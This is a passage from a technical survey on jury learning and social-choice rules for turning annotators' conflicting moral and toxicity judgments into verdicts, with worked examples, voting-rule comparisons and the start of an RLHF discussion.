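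| Always clicks the first option | 50% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Has unusual convictions | 70% | 45% | 8% | 8% |

The errors about the first person are not the model's fault, because that person had no stable view to predict. For the third person, the gap between 45% and 8% is due to the model. Twenty repeated items in each order would be enough to tell these three people apart. Distinguishing someone who changes 15% of their answers from someone who changes 25% would take 100 or more.

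Attention checks and the time spent on each item provide further evidence, though Fleisig and colleagues note that sincere annotators sometimes fail such checks. Annotators can also change their answers because they are unsure, so the team should ask them how confident they are.

A researcher could settle the question for the models in general by adding each annotator's repeat rate to the regression. If the coefficient for disagreement then fell from 0.025 to nearly zero, inconsistent labelling would explain most of the effect. If it hardly changed, the models would be predicting badly even for annotators who label consistently. Some of the 46 datasets may originally have contained a little of this evidence, because they included duplicate texts that the same annotator had rated more than once. When the ratings of a duplicate conflicted, however, Lowmanstone and colleagues kept only one,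 chosen at random.

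## How jury learning reaches a verdict

Jury learning turns an annotator model's predictions into a decision. Gordon and colleagues proposed it to replace the ordinary classifier, which gives one answer without showing whose answer it is. Panels of language models that score text, such as the pool of ten in *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), have only the name in common with jury learning, because they don't predict any human annotator's vote.

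### From seats to a verdict

The deployer first sets the jury composition by filling in a "juror sheet" for each seat. A sheet can ask for one characteristic, such as being conservative, or for several at once, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. It can also name a particular annotator. Gordon and colleagues mostly use twelve seats, as American courts do, but a jury can be any size if the dataset has enough people to fill it. The software then works through five steps:

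1. It draws annotators at random from those who match each sheet.
2. It predicts each juror's label for the new item from the text, the juror's groups and what it has learned about that individual.
3. It combines the predictions, by majority vote if the labels are categories or by averaging if they are numbers.
4. It draws new jurors and repeats the process until it has 100 juries with the same composition.
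5. It sorts the 100 results and reports the middle one, the median, as the verdict.

The extra juries need very little computation because the software predicts every annotator's label once and reuses the predictions. A deployer could also replace the majority vote inside each jury with another decision rule.

Taking the median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the outcome and limits the effect of the model's errors about a small number of jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it does much less against errors that affect most jurors. If the model's predictions were too lenient for a large part of group B, as in the audit example, nearly all 100 juries would be too lenient, and so would their median.

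The software also shows how the juries split, for example 85% "toxic" and 15% "not toxic". The deployer can open any of these juries, compare a juror's predicted vote with the votes of others in the same group, and look up the model's error for that juror. Gordon and colleagues included these displays so that deployers would not treat one woman as speaking for all women, or one conservative for all conservatives.

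### Twelve seats in the shared example

Suppose the model correctly predicts how all 100 annotators in the shared example vote, with 30% of group A and 90% of group B voting "wrong". The table shows what happens as the deployer moves seats from A to B. The last three columns treat each seat as an independent draw.

| Seats for A | Seats for B | Expected share voting "wrong" | Juries reaching "wrong" | Tied juries | Juries reaching "acceptable" |
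|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 45% | 22% | 24% | 54% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| 7 | 5 | 55% | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| 6 | 6 | 60% | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Group B would have 3.6 seats on a jury that matched the annotator pool. Rounding up to four turns a narrow majority for "acceptable" into an expected tie, and a fifth seat produces an expected majority for "wrong".

With six seats each, 30% of the juries don't reach "wrong", but the median of 100 juries is almost always "wrong". With seven and five seats, the median would be "wrong" in roughly two runs out of three and a tie in the others, so a deployer who ran the software twice could get different answers. Drawing more juries would make a median of "wrong" more likely.

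As the number of juries grows, the result depends less and less on who happens to be drawn. For most compositions, the deployer could get the same verdict without any sampling, by weighting each group's predicted share by its seats:

v = (seats for A / 12) × 0.30 + (seats for B / 12) × 0.90

The verdict is "wrong" if v is above 0.5. Jury learning with a majority rule is therefore close to an ordinary majority vote in which the deployer sets each group's weight. If groups A and B have six seats each, an annotator in group B counts 2.3 times as much as one in group A, because group B's 30 annotators share as many seats as group A's 70.

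Sampling shows how much the result varies between juries. The 70% in the last row is the share of sampled juries that reach "wrong", not the probability that the act is wrong or that the model has predicted the votes correctly. This share also depends on the size of the jury. In a larger dataset with the same division of opinion, a jury with 60 members from each group would reach "wrong" more than 99% of the time.

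### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

To show a deployer how much a verdict depends on the jury's composition, Gordon and colleagues search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. They call the result a counterfactual jury.

Write pₖ for the number of seats that group k has now, p*ₖ for its seats on the new jury, sₖ for the group's predicted score and n for the total number of seats. On their toxicity scale, a jury reaches "toxic" when its average score is above 1. To reverse a verdict of "not toxic", the software solves

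minimise Σ (pₖ − p*ₖ)²

subject to Σ p*ₖ = n and (1/n) Σ p*ₖ sₖ > 1

where every p*ₖ is a whole number and none is negative. To reverse a verdict of "toxic", the second condition changes direction.

In the shared example, the scores are 0.30 for A and 0.90 for B, and the threshold is 0.5 instead of 1. A jury with nine seats for A and three for B has an average score of 0.45. Moving one seat from A to B raises the average to exactly 0.5, which isn't enough, and moving two raises it to 0.55. The answer is therefore seven seats for A and five for B, and the squared seat changes add up to 2² + 2² = 8.

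Squaring the seat changes affects the answer when there are more than two groups. Suppose group A's nine seats were split between two smaller groups with identical opinions, one with five seats and the other with four. Taking both seats from one of them would still give a total of 8, but taking one from each would give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The formula therefore spreads the loss across groups, even though two seats move in either case.

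If fewer than half of each group call an act wrong, no allocation of seats between the groups can give an expected majority for "wrong". The search for a jury that would reverse the verdict then fails, which shows that the verdict isn't due to the jury's composition. If moving one seat would reverse the verdict, the deployer has good reason to send the case to a person.

The result is less reassuring than it looks if the search only considers groups, because k in the formula can also stand for an individual annotator. A deployer who kept eight seats for A and four for B but picked the jurors by hand could get any number of "wrong" votes from one to twelve. Drawing jurors at random within each group prevents this, so the published composition describes a jury properly only if the draw was random.

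### Juries that change with the topic

The jury's composition can vary by item. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, six jurors are always chosen in the same way and the other six depend on the text. Those six are women if a tweet contains the #MeToo hashtag, and Black jurors if it contains the Black Lives Matter hashtag. The reasoning is that people targeted by a comment may recognise an attack that others miss.

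A rule based on hashtags will miss an insult to women that doesn't contain a hashtag. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a deployer could instead sort items by topic automatically. This would catch more relevant items, but someone would still have to decide which group to match with each topic.

That decision can determine the verdict. Suppose the default jury in the shared example has eight seats for A and four for B, and a topic rule replaces half of the jurors with members of group B. The jury then has four members from A and eight from B, which raises the expected share voting "wrong" from 50% to 70%. If the software assigns the item to the wrong topic, the jury may reach the opposite verdict.

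Choosing jurors is harder for moral questions, because people often disagree about who has a stake in an act. If a story is about a man who refuses to take in his ageing father, someone could argue for more older jurors, more carers or more people estranged from their parents. Each choice favours a different view of what the story is about.

### The network that predicts the votes

Gordon and colleagues built their annotator model from a language model and a recommender system, the kind of software that predicts which films a customer will like. Like the annotator model, a recommender system has to predict many people's reactions from a few past choices by each person. It can usually use other customers' ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated a new comment. The annotator model therefore has to predict a juror's reaction from the comment's text and from how that juror and similar people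 rated other comments.

BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the comment into a list of numbers. The network also learns a vector of 32 numbers for each annotator and each group. The group vectors let it use labels from similar people when an annotator has supplied only a few, and the annotator's own vector records how that person differs from their groups.

The software joins these lists end to end into one long list, x₀, and passes it through three "cross layers". In the usual version of this design, each layer computes

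xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗ xₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

where Wₗ and bₗ are learned and ⊙ multiplies the numbers in matching positions. The multiplication lets the effect of the annotator depend on the text. Suppose one number in x₀ measures how strongly a comment mocks religion and another measures how religious the annotator is. A cross layer can include their product, which is large only if both are large. The network can then predict that a religious annotator will object to this comment without predicting that she will object more to every comment. The vectors of Mokhberian and colleagues could only make an annotator stricter or more lenient across the board, at least with a single linear output layer.

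Three ordinary layers then learn other patterns, and a final layer produces the predicted rating. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Gordon and colleagues first trained BERTweet on a separate toxicity dataset, then trained the whole network together for two passes through the data. They then froze BERTweet and trained the rest for eight more passes, because such language models soon start to memorise their training data, while the new vectors need more training.

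### How accurate the predictions were

The evidence in the original study comes entirely from ratings of how toxic comments are, not from moral judgments. A pool of 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each annotator rated at least 20 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). They also reported their gender, race, age, education and politics, whether they were parents, and whether religion was important to them.

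Gordon and colleagues tested the network on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that were not in its training data. They measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings.

| Model | MAE for individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, one prediction per comment | 0.90 |
| Network with group information only | 0.81 |
| Full network, with group and individual information | 0.61 |

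About two thirds of the improvement came from adding the annotators' identities. A deployer usually chooses jurors by group, but the accuracy of their predicted votes depends mainly on what the network has learned about individual annotators.

Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same dataset in which adjusting a toxicity model's scores up or down by a fixed amount for each annotator made it far more accurate for individuals. They did not compare their network with a model of that kind, so the table doesn't show how much their more elaborate design contributed beyond measuring each annotator's strictness.

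The network also reduced the differences between groups.

| Annotators | Number in the test | MAE, ordinary classifier | MAE, full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The ordinary classifier's error was 35% higher for Black annotators than for Asian annotators, while the full network's was about 5% higher. The smallest group in the table had the lowest error, so the network didn't simply do best for the groups with the most data. The test included 11,262 annotators, with only about two ratings from each. That is enough to compare large groups but not to identify the individuals whose judgments the network predicts badly.

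Gordon and colleagues tested whole juries on 550 comments that ten people had rated. They treated those ten as the jury and compared the average of their actual ratings with the average of their predicted ratings. The MAE was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Averaging helps because some predictions are too high and others too low. If the individual errors had been independent, averaging over ten people should have reduced an error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The higher figure of 0.27 suggests that the network tends to misjudge several jurors in the same direction on the same comment, although the two tests used different sets of comments.

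Gordon and colleagues turned averages into verdicts by counting an average of 1 or more as toxic. An error of 0.27 matters most near that threshold. A comment whose real average was 0.9 could easily be judged toxic by mistake. Averaging also allows the verdict to go against the majority of jurors. If three of the twelve rate a comment 4 and the other nine rate it 0, the average is exactly 1 and the verdict is "toxic".

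The ten-person test used the people who had rated each comment, so it shows that the network can combine predictions for known annotators. It did not test whether a jury with a specified composition would reach the same verdict as twelve new recruits who matched its juror sheets.

### Later tests of the method

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the jury-learning network with a newer language model. They tested it on five datasets covering toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations and the quality of doctors' communication with patients. The network was often among the second-best systems at predicting individual ratings, but it did much worse on toxicity, the task Gordon and colleagues designed it for.

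The way the researchers split the data may explain part of this. On the other four datasets, between 85% and 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, but on toxicity only 40% did. For an annotator who wasn't in the training data, the network has to rely on the text and the person's groups. In the original study, removing individual information raised the error from 0.61 to 0.81. The split can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers' own model was tested on the same unfamiliar annotators and did better. That model sends each prediction through a few specialised subnetworks, selected partly by the annotator's demographics.

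Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, looked more closely at what group information contributes. They used part of the same toxicity data to predict whether each annotator would call a comment toxic. A model trained on majority labels had an F1 score of 0.49, and one with a separate output head for each annotator scored 0.54. Models given a combination of annotator characteristics, including politics, income and the importance of religion, scored between 0.62 and 0.65.

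This appears to contradict Orlikowski and colleagues, who found no benefit from group information in the same dataset. Zhang and Çöltekin say the results differ because they combined annotators' characteristics and because the earlier model's separate heads had too few labels to learn from. But many of their test annotators had also labelled training data, so their model may have recognised individuals from their characteristics, as Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found on other datasets.

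### Moral verdicts

Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, tested the kind of predictions a moral jury would need, though they did not form juries. They predicted the judgments of about 13,000 people on disputes from the Reddit forum that Henderson and colleagues also studied.

The best model was right 86% of the time when its training data included other people's verdicts on the same dispute. On new disputes, the five models were right between 67% and 70% of the time, roughly the same as always siding with the poster. Macro F1 fell from 83 to between 53 and 56.

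A jury is most useful for new cases, where the predictions were weakest. If a model predicts nearly the same judgment for every commenter on a new dispute, changing the jurors will hardly change the verdict. The deployer might then conclude that people of all kinds agree about the act, when the model has failed to predict their disagreement.

Good individual predictions may not be enough to produce a good overall label either. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their annotator models offer no strong way to combine the predictions.

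Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, did form juries on moral questions, but with simulated jurors. Each juror was a personal reward model, which scores possible answers according to one person's preferences. In her experiment, a juror's score for an answer i was

R(i) = w · φ(i)

where φ(i) describes how strongly the answer expresses six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority, and w records how much the juror values each one. Freedman invented populations for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and estimated each juror's weights from 20 comparisons between answers. The estimated jurors ranked pairs of new answers in the same order as the true ones between 86% and 91% of the time.

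She then drew 200 juries of 30 people for each composition and asked them to choose among answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When each juror voted for a favourite answer about gender equality, every 16th-century jury chose one answer and every 21st-century jury chose another. Juries drawn equally from all three centuries were less predictable, and their most common choice won only 55% of draws on gender equality and 47% on marriage.

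The effect of composition follows from the weights Freedman chose for each century, so it isn't evidence about real people's morals. But the variation between mixed juries is a practical problem. Gordon and colleagues can take a median because toxicity ratings have an order, but answers to a moral question often don't, and then the deployer needs another way to combine the juries' verdicts.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) extends jury learning to the testing of language models. If juror k gives answer y to question x a score of jₖ(x, y), the whole jury's score is

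w(j₁(x, y), …, jₙ(x, y))

where w is whatever rule the deployer uses to combine the jurors' scores. The paper adds that human annotators should ideally validate such evaluations. For moral verdicts, a team could recruit several real juries with the same composition, show them acts that the model has never seen, and compare their votes with the predicted ones. It would have to include divisive acts, since a model can get unanimous cases right without knowing anything about individual jurors.

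### Differences from a court jury

Gordon and colleagues took two ideas from the American jury: a group votes instead of one person deciding, and the group is selected through some process. They state that they did not try to reproduce the jury's other features.

The predicted jurors never deliberate. In a courtroom, jurors can persuade each other and correct misunderstandings of the case. Discussion can also make a group more extreme, so leaving it out has some advantages. But if the annotators in the shared example disagreed because the text didn't say whether the person affected had consented, twelve people discussing it would probably notice the omission, while the software would just count their predicted votes.

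A court jury hears witnesses and arguments from both sides, but the network's only information about the case is the text of the item. The predicted verdict therefore can't account for what happened next or for anything the person telling the story left out.

The software predicts the votes of real annotators, who take no part in the verdict themselves. They may not know that the case exists, and they can't explain their predicted votes, correct them or refuse to serve. The predictions are based on the opinions they held when they labelled the data. If an annotator has since changed their mind, the model will keep predicting the old vote until the team collects new labels and retrains it.

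Freedman proposes replacing jurors regularly to limit this last problem. Her method recruits new people in each period and keeps only those from the most recent ω periods. If the population's values shift by at most δ per period, on a suitable measure of distance, the part of the jury's error that comes from outdated views is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. Keeping jurors for five periods would limit this error to 2δ, and keeping them for one would remove it. But a shorter window leaves fewer jurors, so the jury becomes a less reliable sample of the population.

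## Choosing the rule that turns votes into a decision

However a deployer fills the seats, the software still has to combine the jurors' votes. Gordon and colleagues take a majority vote or an average within each jury, so jury learning keeps majority rule but changes whose votes are counted. In the shared example, on a jury with six seats for each group, the jurors who accept the act are outvoted, as the 48 annotators were in the original vote.

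The voting rule can matter more than how seats are divided between groups A and B. If a quarter of the votes were enough for a verdict of "wrong", that would be the expected verdict however the seats were divided, because even a jury drawn entirely from group A would average 30% of votes for "wrong". If the rule required 95%, no division of seats would make "wrong" the expected verdict.

### Six rules and two acts

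The table applies six rules to the act in the shared example and to the second act from the discussion of soft labels, which 5% of group A and 90% of group B call wrong. It assumes that the model predicts these shares correctly.

| Rule | First act (48% say "wrong") | Second act (about 30% say "wrong") |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Two thirds needed for "wrong" | Acceptable | Acceptable |
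| More than 25% needed for "wrong" | Wrong | Wrong |
| Veto for any group whose own majority objects | Wrong | Wrong |
| Protect the worst-off group | Wrong | Acceptable |
| No verdict between 40% and 60% | No verdict | Acceptable |

A simple majority overrules as few people as possible, which for the first act means 48 instead of 52. But it does not account for how strongly those people object or whether the same people lose every time. Anyone who controls recruitment can also tip a close vote by adding a few annotators from one group.

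A supermajority rule favours the verdict that applies when the vote falls short. Requiring two thirds for "wrong" protects people who want to perform the act. If the deployer required two thirds for "acceptable" instead, the 52% who accept the first act would not be enough, and it would count as wrong. The deployer can therefore favour one side by choosing which verdict needs the supermajority.

The 25% threshold comes from the costs of two possible mistakes. Write p for the probability that the act is wrong, c₁ for the cost of permitting a wrong act and c₂ for the cost of forbidding an acceptable one. Permitting the act has an expected cost of p × c₁, and forbidding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c₂. Forbidding is cheaper when

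p > c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

If wrongly permitting is three times as bad as wrongly forbidding, the threshold is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%, and a share of 48% yields "wrong". Majority rule is the case where both mistakes are equally bad. Weighting the mistakes protects people who would suffer from the worse one, but small differences in the weights can change the verdict. In the shared example, wrongly permitting has to be only about 8% worse than wrongly forbidding to reverse the majority's verdict. A deployer who wants a particular answer can choose weights that produce it, so it is safer to set the weights before anyone sees the votes.

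The formula also requires the probability that the act is wrong, but 48% is the share of annotators who think it is. A deployer could avoid this problem by treating the costs as weights on people's complaints. Labeling the act "acceptable" would then overrule 48 people, with a total complaint of 48 × 3 = 144, while labeling it "wrong" would overrule 52 people, with a total of 52. This version doesn't assume a hidden correct answer, but the deployer would need a reason to give one side's complaints three times the weight.

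A group veto protects a united minority, including on the second act, where group B's objection barely shows in the overall share. But the veto can apply to only one of the two verdicts. In the shared example, 70% of group A would object to forbidding the act, so if both groups could veto either verdict, they would block both. The rule also gives great power to whoever defines the groups. A small group with the same opinions as group A can have an objecting majority by chance. This would happen to about 16% of groups of five, and if a deployer recognised ten such groups, there would be an 83% chance that at least one objected. Prediction errors can also remove a veto. In the earlier audit example, the model predicted that only half of group B would call the act wrong, which isn't a majority.

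To protect the worst-off group, a deployer can find the largest share of any group that each verdict would overrule, then choose the verdict with the smaller share. For the first act, "acceptable" would overrule 90% of group B and "wrong" would overrule 70% of group A, so the rule chooses "wrong". For the second act, "wrong" would overrule 95% of group A, so the rule chooses "acceptable". Group size makes no difference, so a group of three people can outweigh a group of 70.

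These shares also ignore how much each person has at stake. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2. A rule that multiplies the benefits selects the first answer, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, and so does a rule that maximizes the benefit to the worst-off half. But the deployer has to know the size of the benefits to apply either rule. If each annotator makes only one comparison, an even split could come from people who hardly care or from two sides with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to tell these populations apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

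Declining to decide avoids presenting a contested judgment as settled, but it usually still leads to an outcome. For example, a disputed post stays online until someone removes it, so a deployer that sent such posts to a review queue nobody reads would in effect be permitting them.

The deployer must also recognise contested cases, and predicted votes may be a poor way to do it. Homayounirad and colleagues tried to predict when annotators would disagree about which values an argument expressed. When they predicted each annotator's labels and checked whether the predictions differed, their best F1 score was 0.36, below the 0.51 they got by guessing at random. A model trained to predict disagreement directly scored 0.80. The test covered only four annotators and eight values. The researchers also balanced the training data only for the direct models, which may explain part of the gap. Still,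 real people may disagree even when a predicted jury is nearly unanimous.

### Averages and minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging can give a minority less influence than its share of the group. This can happen even though averaging may seem gentler than voting, since everyone's opinion has some effect on an average.

They studied a method that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which used data from the Moral Machine. This website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups of people it should sacrifice. The dataset contained about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people. The method describes each outcome by a list of numbers x, such as how many pedestrians would die, and each visitor by a list of weights θ.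 An outcome's score for a visitor is θ · x, which multiplies each number by the visitor's weight for it and adds up the results. To combine everyone's preferences, the method averages their weights, and the car chooses the outcome that scores higher with the averaged weights.

Feffer and colleagues simplified the population to two groups, each with identical preferences among its members. They asked how often the averaged weights side with the minority when the groups disagree. If each set of weights is an arrow of length one, the answer is a ratio of two angles:

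minority's share of disputed cases = (angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's) / (angle between the two groups' arrows)

The table uses this formula for a minority of 30%.

| Cases on which the groups disagree | Disputed cases that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of disputed cases, and its share falls as the groups move further apart. Two arrows that point in nearly opposite directions mostly cancel, and the remainder points the majority's way. The minority still does better under averaging than under a separate majority vote on each case, where it would lose every time. The same arithmetic applies to simulated jurors like Freedman's. They also score answers with weights, so averaging their scores amounts to averaging their weights.

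These figures assume that people report their preferences honestly. If they don't, the majority can exaggerate in the direction opposite to the minority's report until the average matches the majority's true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its report. With a minority of 30%, such an outcome exists unless the groups disagree on more than about 86% of cases. Group members can exaggerate without conspiring, but they need to know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Paid annotators seldom know either, so the risk is greater when a deployer openly invites communities to contribute labels.

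People can use a simpler version of the same tactic when they rate on a scale. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. Jury learning averages the ratings within each jury and then takes the median across juries. This limits the effect of one person who exaggerates, but not of a whole group that exaggerates and has seats on every jury.

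Replacing averages with medians disadvantages minorities. In the example, the person who preferred 3 has no effect on the median. Feffer and colleagues found that, for the two groups in the Moral Machine problem, taking the median of each weight removes any one person's incentive to lie but lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest.

They also consider choosing one person at random and following that person's preferences. A minority of 30% would then have a 30% chance of prevailing, and nobody could gain by lying about their preferences. Critics have objected that this leaves too much to chance when a decision is very important. In the shared example, a randomly chosen annotator would say "wrong" 48% of the time, so two people who did the same thing could get opposite verdicts.

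### More than two verdicts

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train language models on human feedback already combine preferences, usually without stating the rule. They want developers to choose explicitly who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. In one of their proposals, which resembles jury learning, a model would predict how a representative sample of people would rate each answer, and developers would combine the predictions using a stated rule.

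Choosing a rule is harder with more than two possible verdicts. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Three well-known rules pick three different winners from these ballots:

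- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is Z, and transfers its votes. X then beats Y by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Since these results go round in a circle, the rule drops the narrowest one, X's win over Y, and Y comes first.

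A deployer who saw the ballots before choosing the rule could pick any winner. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that a better formula can't remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose there are three or more options, and a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, puts one option above another whenever everyone does, and ranks each pair using only people's preferences between those two. Such a rule must always follow the preferences of one particular person. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a reasonable rule must give up the last condition and let opinions about a third option affect how the other two rank.

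Halpern and colleagues also discuss responding to circular majorities by choosing an option at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority comparison. For the ballots above, it would choose Y about 64% of the time, X 27% and Z 9%. The 48 annotators in the shared example would gain nothing from it, because when one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks that option.

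Changing the list of permitted answers can also change the winner. Suppose a deployer replaces "acceptable" with two labels, "acceptable" and "acceptable but unkind", and the 52 annotators who accept the act split equally between them. If the most common label wins, "wrong" now wins with 48 votes against 26 and 26. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a vote between two restaurants, where someone lists one of them twice because it has two floors. They want rules that are unaffected by such near-duplicates.

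Majorities can contradict themselves across related questions. Suppose the first of three jurors thinks that an act breaks a promise, that breaking this promise would be wrong, and therefore that the act is wrong. The second agrees that the act breaks the promise but thinks that doing so is fine. The third thinks that breaking the promise would be wrong but that this act doesn't break it. Two of the three then think that the act breaks the promise, and two think that breaking it would be wrong, yet two think that the act isn't wrong. Software that takes a separate vote on each question would record all three majority answers.

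### What a majority can know

One reason to follow a majority is that it may be more likely than an individual to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of n voters independently has the same probability p of choosing it. If n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

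where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, this probability rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards zero.

| Voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
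|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Conitzer and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to support broad feedback on whether a model's answers are true, and add that a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. For moral questions, the theorem applies only if a correct moral answer exists and voters are better than chance at finding it. The shared example gives some reason to doubt the second condition. Only 10% of group B got the answer right if the act is acceptable, and only 30% of group A did if it is wrong, so one group did much worse than chance on this act whichever answer is correct.

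The independence of votes is just as doubtful. People who learned their morality from the same parents, schools or religion can all make the same mistake, and adding more of them won't correct it. Predicted votes are even less independent because one network produces them all and seems to make errors in the same direction for several jurors.

Even if every condition held, the share of annotators who voted "wrong" would not be the probability that the act is wrong. Suppose each of the 100 annotators independently had a 60% chance of being right, and both answers were equally likely before the vote. A result of 52 to 48 would then favour "acceptable" by odds of (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about five to one, so the probability that the act is wrong would be about 16%. That is below the 25% threshold, so the deployer should permit the act. Treating the 48% share as the probability gave the opposite verdict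 from the same votes and threshold. A deployer therefore needs to state what the votes are meant to be evidence of before applying a threshold to them.

### The dispute over Delphi

The difference between what people believe and what is right was central to a dispute about Delphi, a language model that judges descriptions of everyday acts. Jiang and colleagues, who presented Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), trained it on moral judgments compiled from existing sources, including online forums.

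*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the project, objects to treating ethics as something a model can learn from examples and then get right or wrong. It quotes an earlier description of ethical inquiry as "not a test to be passed or a culture to be interrogated". On this view, common opinion doesn't prove what is morally correct, however accurately a model reproduces it.

One reply is that Delphi, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, is a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong, rather than normative ethics, the study of what is right or wrong. A description of people's beliefs can be accurate even if the beliefs are mistaken, just as an opinion poll can accurately report a prejudice.

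The critique rejects this reply and calls Delphi "an inconsistent model of normative ethics". It has a good case, because Jiang and colleagues also said they wanted to assess how well language models "make moral decisions". A user who asks whether an act is wrong and gets the answer "it's wrong" has received a moral verdict, whatever the developers call it. A purely descriptive answer would specify whose opinions it reported and how many of those people disagreed.

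Jury learning can give an answer of that kind. For example, it might predict that 60% of a jury with six members from each group would call an act wrong, and researchers could test that prediction by recruiting such a jury. But a deployer who deletes a post based on the prediction is making a normative decision, which the prediction's accuracy doesn't justify.

### Voting as a fair procedure

Voting can also be justified without assuming that majorities are wise. People who have to share one decision and can't agree on the correct answer may still agree on a fair way to decide. May's theorem shows that, with two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets three modest requirements. The rule should treat all voters alike, it should treat both options alike, and one voter changing sides should break a tie. If 100 people vote, the first two requirements make 50 to 50 a tie, and the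 third makes 51 votes enough to win. A supermajority or a cost threshold treats the options differently, and a jury with reserved seats treats the voters differently.

Gordon and colleagues defend jury learning as a procedure, writing that "we make claims around the correctness of the process", and don't promise fair outcomes. Yet their process gives up the equal treatment of voters that makes a simple majority attractive. Conitzer and colleagues call this requirement anonymity, meaning that the result should stay the same if two voters swap ballots. They leave open whether it should apply to AI, where developers might want to give more weight to experienced evaluators or less to people who copy others.

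A fair procedure can weight votes unequally if there is a good reason to. Someone might argue that the people an act affects should have more say, or that group B has lost so many earlier votes that equal counting no longer gives it a real share of power. These are moral arguments, and people who disagree about the act may also disagree about them, so it matters who sets the rule.

A fair vote also gives the losers a reason to accept the result, because they had their say and could try to persuade the others. Feffer and colleagues therefore suggest that systems combining people's moral preferences may also need channels for communication and debate. The annotators on a predicted jury have no chance to argue their case to each other, so a member of group A who is outvoted because group B has more seats lacks this reason to accept the verdict.

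## Training language models on conflicting moral judgments

Conitzer and colleagues' point about unstated voting rules applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences. Annotators compare a language model's answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score highly. The reward model's scores still reflect how closely the annotators were divided, but the second stage can leave users seeing only the answer that a slight majority preferred.

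### From 52 votes to one answer

Suppose users ask a chatbot about the act in the shared example, and it can answer "wrong" or "acceptable". All 100 annotators compare the two answers and choose the one they agree with, so 52 prefer "acceptable".

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the standard mathematics. If the reward model gives answer y the score r(y), the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

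P(y₁ over y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂))

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the annotators' choices. As with soft labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the observed one, which here requires

r("acceptable") − r("wrong") = log(0.52/0.48) = 0.08

A 90 to 10 preference would give a gap of 2.20.

In the second stage, the developer adjusts the language model's probabilities, π, to maximise

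average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

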